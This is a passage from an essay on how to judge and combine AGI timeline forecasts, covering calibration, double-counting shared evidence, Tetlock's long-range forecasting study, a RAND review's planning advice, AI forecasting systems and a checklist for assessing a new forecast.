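No AGI forecast has resolved as "yes", so *a* for AGI has to be estimated from other questions. Recent benchmark forecasts suggest a positive *a*, while forecasts of physical skills such as folding laundry suggest a negative one. The Metaculus definition includes both kinds of task, so leaving *a* at zero and accepting a range of roughly 40–70% is more honest than choosing a correction.

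An overconfident forecast of a date has quartiles that are too close together. If only 40% of outcomes fall between a crowd's quartiles, instead of half, and the rest are split evenly before and after, then the date the crowd gives a 25% chance should get 30%. This correction would slightly raise the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and barely change the figure for 2031, which is close to the median.

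### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging a forecast with a base rate makes sense only if the forecasters neglected the base rate or read too much into the evidence. Suppose Metaculus users started from Laplace's 6.5% and updated to 56%, which means they treated their evidence as having a Bayes factor of 18. Averaging the log-odds with equal weights reduces that factor to its square root, 4.3. This assumes that the users exaggerated the evidence fourfold, and few people who average the two numbers have a reason to believe that they did. A reader who thinks the users judged the evidence correctly has no reason to adjust the 56%.

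Laplace's rule also deserves little weight because it ignores how close researchers now are to their goal.

Forecasts can also rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason for their November update, and their update also appears on the Metaculus page. Someone who averages forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and a few bloggers who reacted to METR's report is counting that report several times.

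How to combine forecasts depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Imagine that the base rate for some event is 10% and two forecasters both say 30%. If they read the same report, the answer is still 30%. If each has separate evidence, both Bayes factors apply to the base rate, and the combined probability is 62%. When forecasters have separate evidence, Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement, and his co-authors recommend starting from the base rate and considering how far each forecaster moved from it. If forecasters share information and differ only through random error, simple averaging is enough. AGI forecasters read much the same posts, so they are closer to that case, although employees of AI companies know things that others don't.

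### Accuracy over longer periods

The best test of probability forecasts over decades is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated how likely various countries were to declare and test nuclear weapons, and how likely national borders were to change, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

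Specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. So the rate of decline depends on the subject, and skill at five-year forecasts is an encouraging sign for longer ones.

Tetlock and colleagues deliberately gave the forecasters a fair chance by choosing things that change slowly, have known causes, and had changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The results also depend on a few rare events. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

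The end of 2031 is five years away, the shortest period in that study, so distance alone is a poor reason to dismiss a forecast for it. Distance is a much stronger objection to the survey median of 2047. AGI has also never happened, and experts disagree about what would cause it, so the study is better evidence that some long-range forecasting skill exists than that any particular group's date for AGI is right.

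Older exercises are little help in measuring the decline. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* quotes the main finding of Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, which was that little can be learned from these exercises because forecasters were often vague, rarely gave probabilities, and predicted things that are now hard to check.

People also miscalculate how risk accumulates over long periods. If the yearly risk is constant, a 20% chance within five years becomes 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues describe some forecasters who go from 20% to 40% to 100%, and others who go from 50% to 60% to 60%. Either pattern can be right if the yearly risk changes, but the forecaster should be able to explain why it changes.

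### Does tournament skill carry over?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives two reasons to doubt that their skill transfers to long-term questions. Long-term questions offer too few rounds of prediction and correction to learn from. Short-term forecasting may also teach habits that fail over longer periods, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than one thinks. That habit would produce the kind of errors that superforecasters made on AI.

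Sarma and colleagues also point out that superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. This shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give knowledge of AI relative to skill at forecasting. That is still true for AGI dates, although the scored questions about AI progress since 2022 give the specialists some support.

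### The advice in the RAND review

In the same review, from April 2026, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to treat specific years as tentative. They rate six signals for consistency and independence. They give a "high" rating to growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates, but a "low" rating to specific dates, which would include "50% by 2031".

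The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all saw the same AI models come out and may have changed their forecasts for that one reason. The review also repeats the claim that experts' AI predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, years after Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the claim was a mistake.

The review's planning advice doesn't depend on either point. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and the review recommends treating early AGI the same way. Security measures should take effect as soon as a dangerous capability exists, while support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Governments can adjust labour policy once effects on jobs are visible, provided that they build the retraining and benefit systems beforehand.

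Sarma and colleagues also suggest events that should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. Given METR's November estimate of a work-week, the first may happen soon.

The review is less convincing when it calls the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". It warns elsewhere that many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready in time if AGI came very soon, and three extra years would make a large difference to those preparations.

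It also recommends more conditional forecasts. Officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change that probability, so forecasters should estimate how AGI dates would shift under different policies.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI could in principle supply thousands of such forecasts cheaply. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a program leads a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process.

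AI forecasting systems improved quickly. On ForecastBench, which compares AI with human forecasters, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament.

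In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reverses his view from a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but he is cautious about the tournaments, which he compares to exhibition matches. He thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. This capacity for research lets the system support almost every step of a forecast with base rates, although it is sometimes overconfident and misses connections that people would make.

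Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November AI equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and asked how far that success would extend. Conditional questions, the kind of forecast the RAND review prioritizes, are a weak point. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at them, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

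Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it did. Some experts deny that there is an anomaly, and their objection has some merit because the surprises are not independent.

An AI forecaster's strengths also help little in predicting AGI. AGI has no agreed reference class, so more research into base rates won't settle the starting probability. An AI that searches the web for evidence about AGI will find the Metaculus median, the AI Futures Project's update and the surveys. Its answer would summarize them usefully, but a reader should hesitate to count it as another independent forecast.

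### Checklist for a new forecast

1. Find the exact event and who decides whether it has happened. Mowshowitz lists six different things that people mean by AI "timelines", from the first system with some capability to human extinction.
2. Note when the forecasters answered, and whether "by 2031" includes 2031.
3. Look for assumptions, such as "no deliberate slowdown" or "if AGI arrives this century".
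4. Get a second date from the same forecast and work out the yearly chances. Someone who gives 20% within five years and 25% within ten expects the hazard to fall from 4.4% to 1.3% a year, and should have a reason.
5. Check whether the figure is a mean or a median, and whether anyone stated it or somebody interpolated it.
6. Compare it with a base rate, calculate the Bayes factor needed to get from one to the other, and ask whether the evidence is that strong.
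7. Before averaging it with other forecasts, check whether they all rely on the same report.
8. Try the decision at both ends of the plausible range. If the answer is the same, more adjustment is a waste of time.
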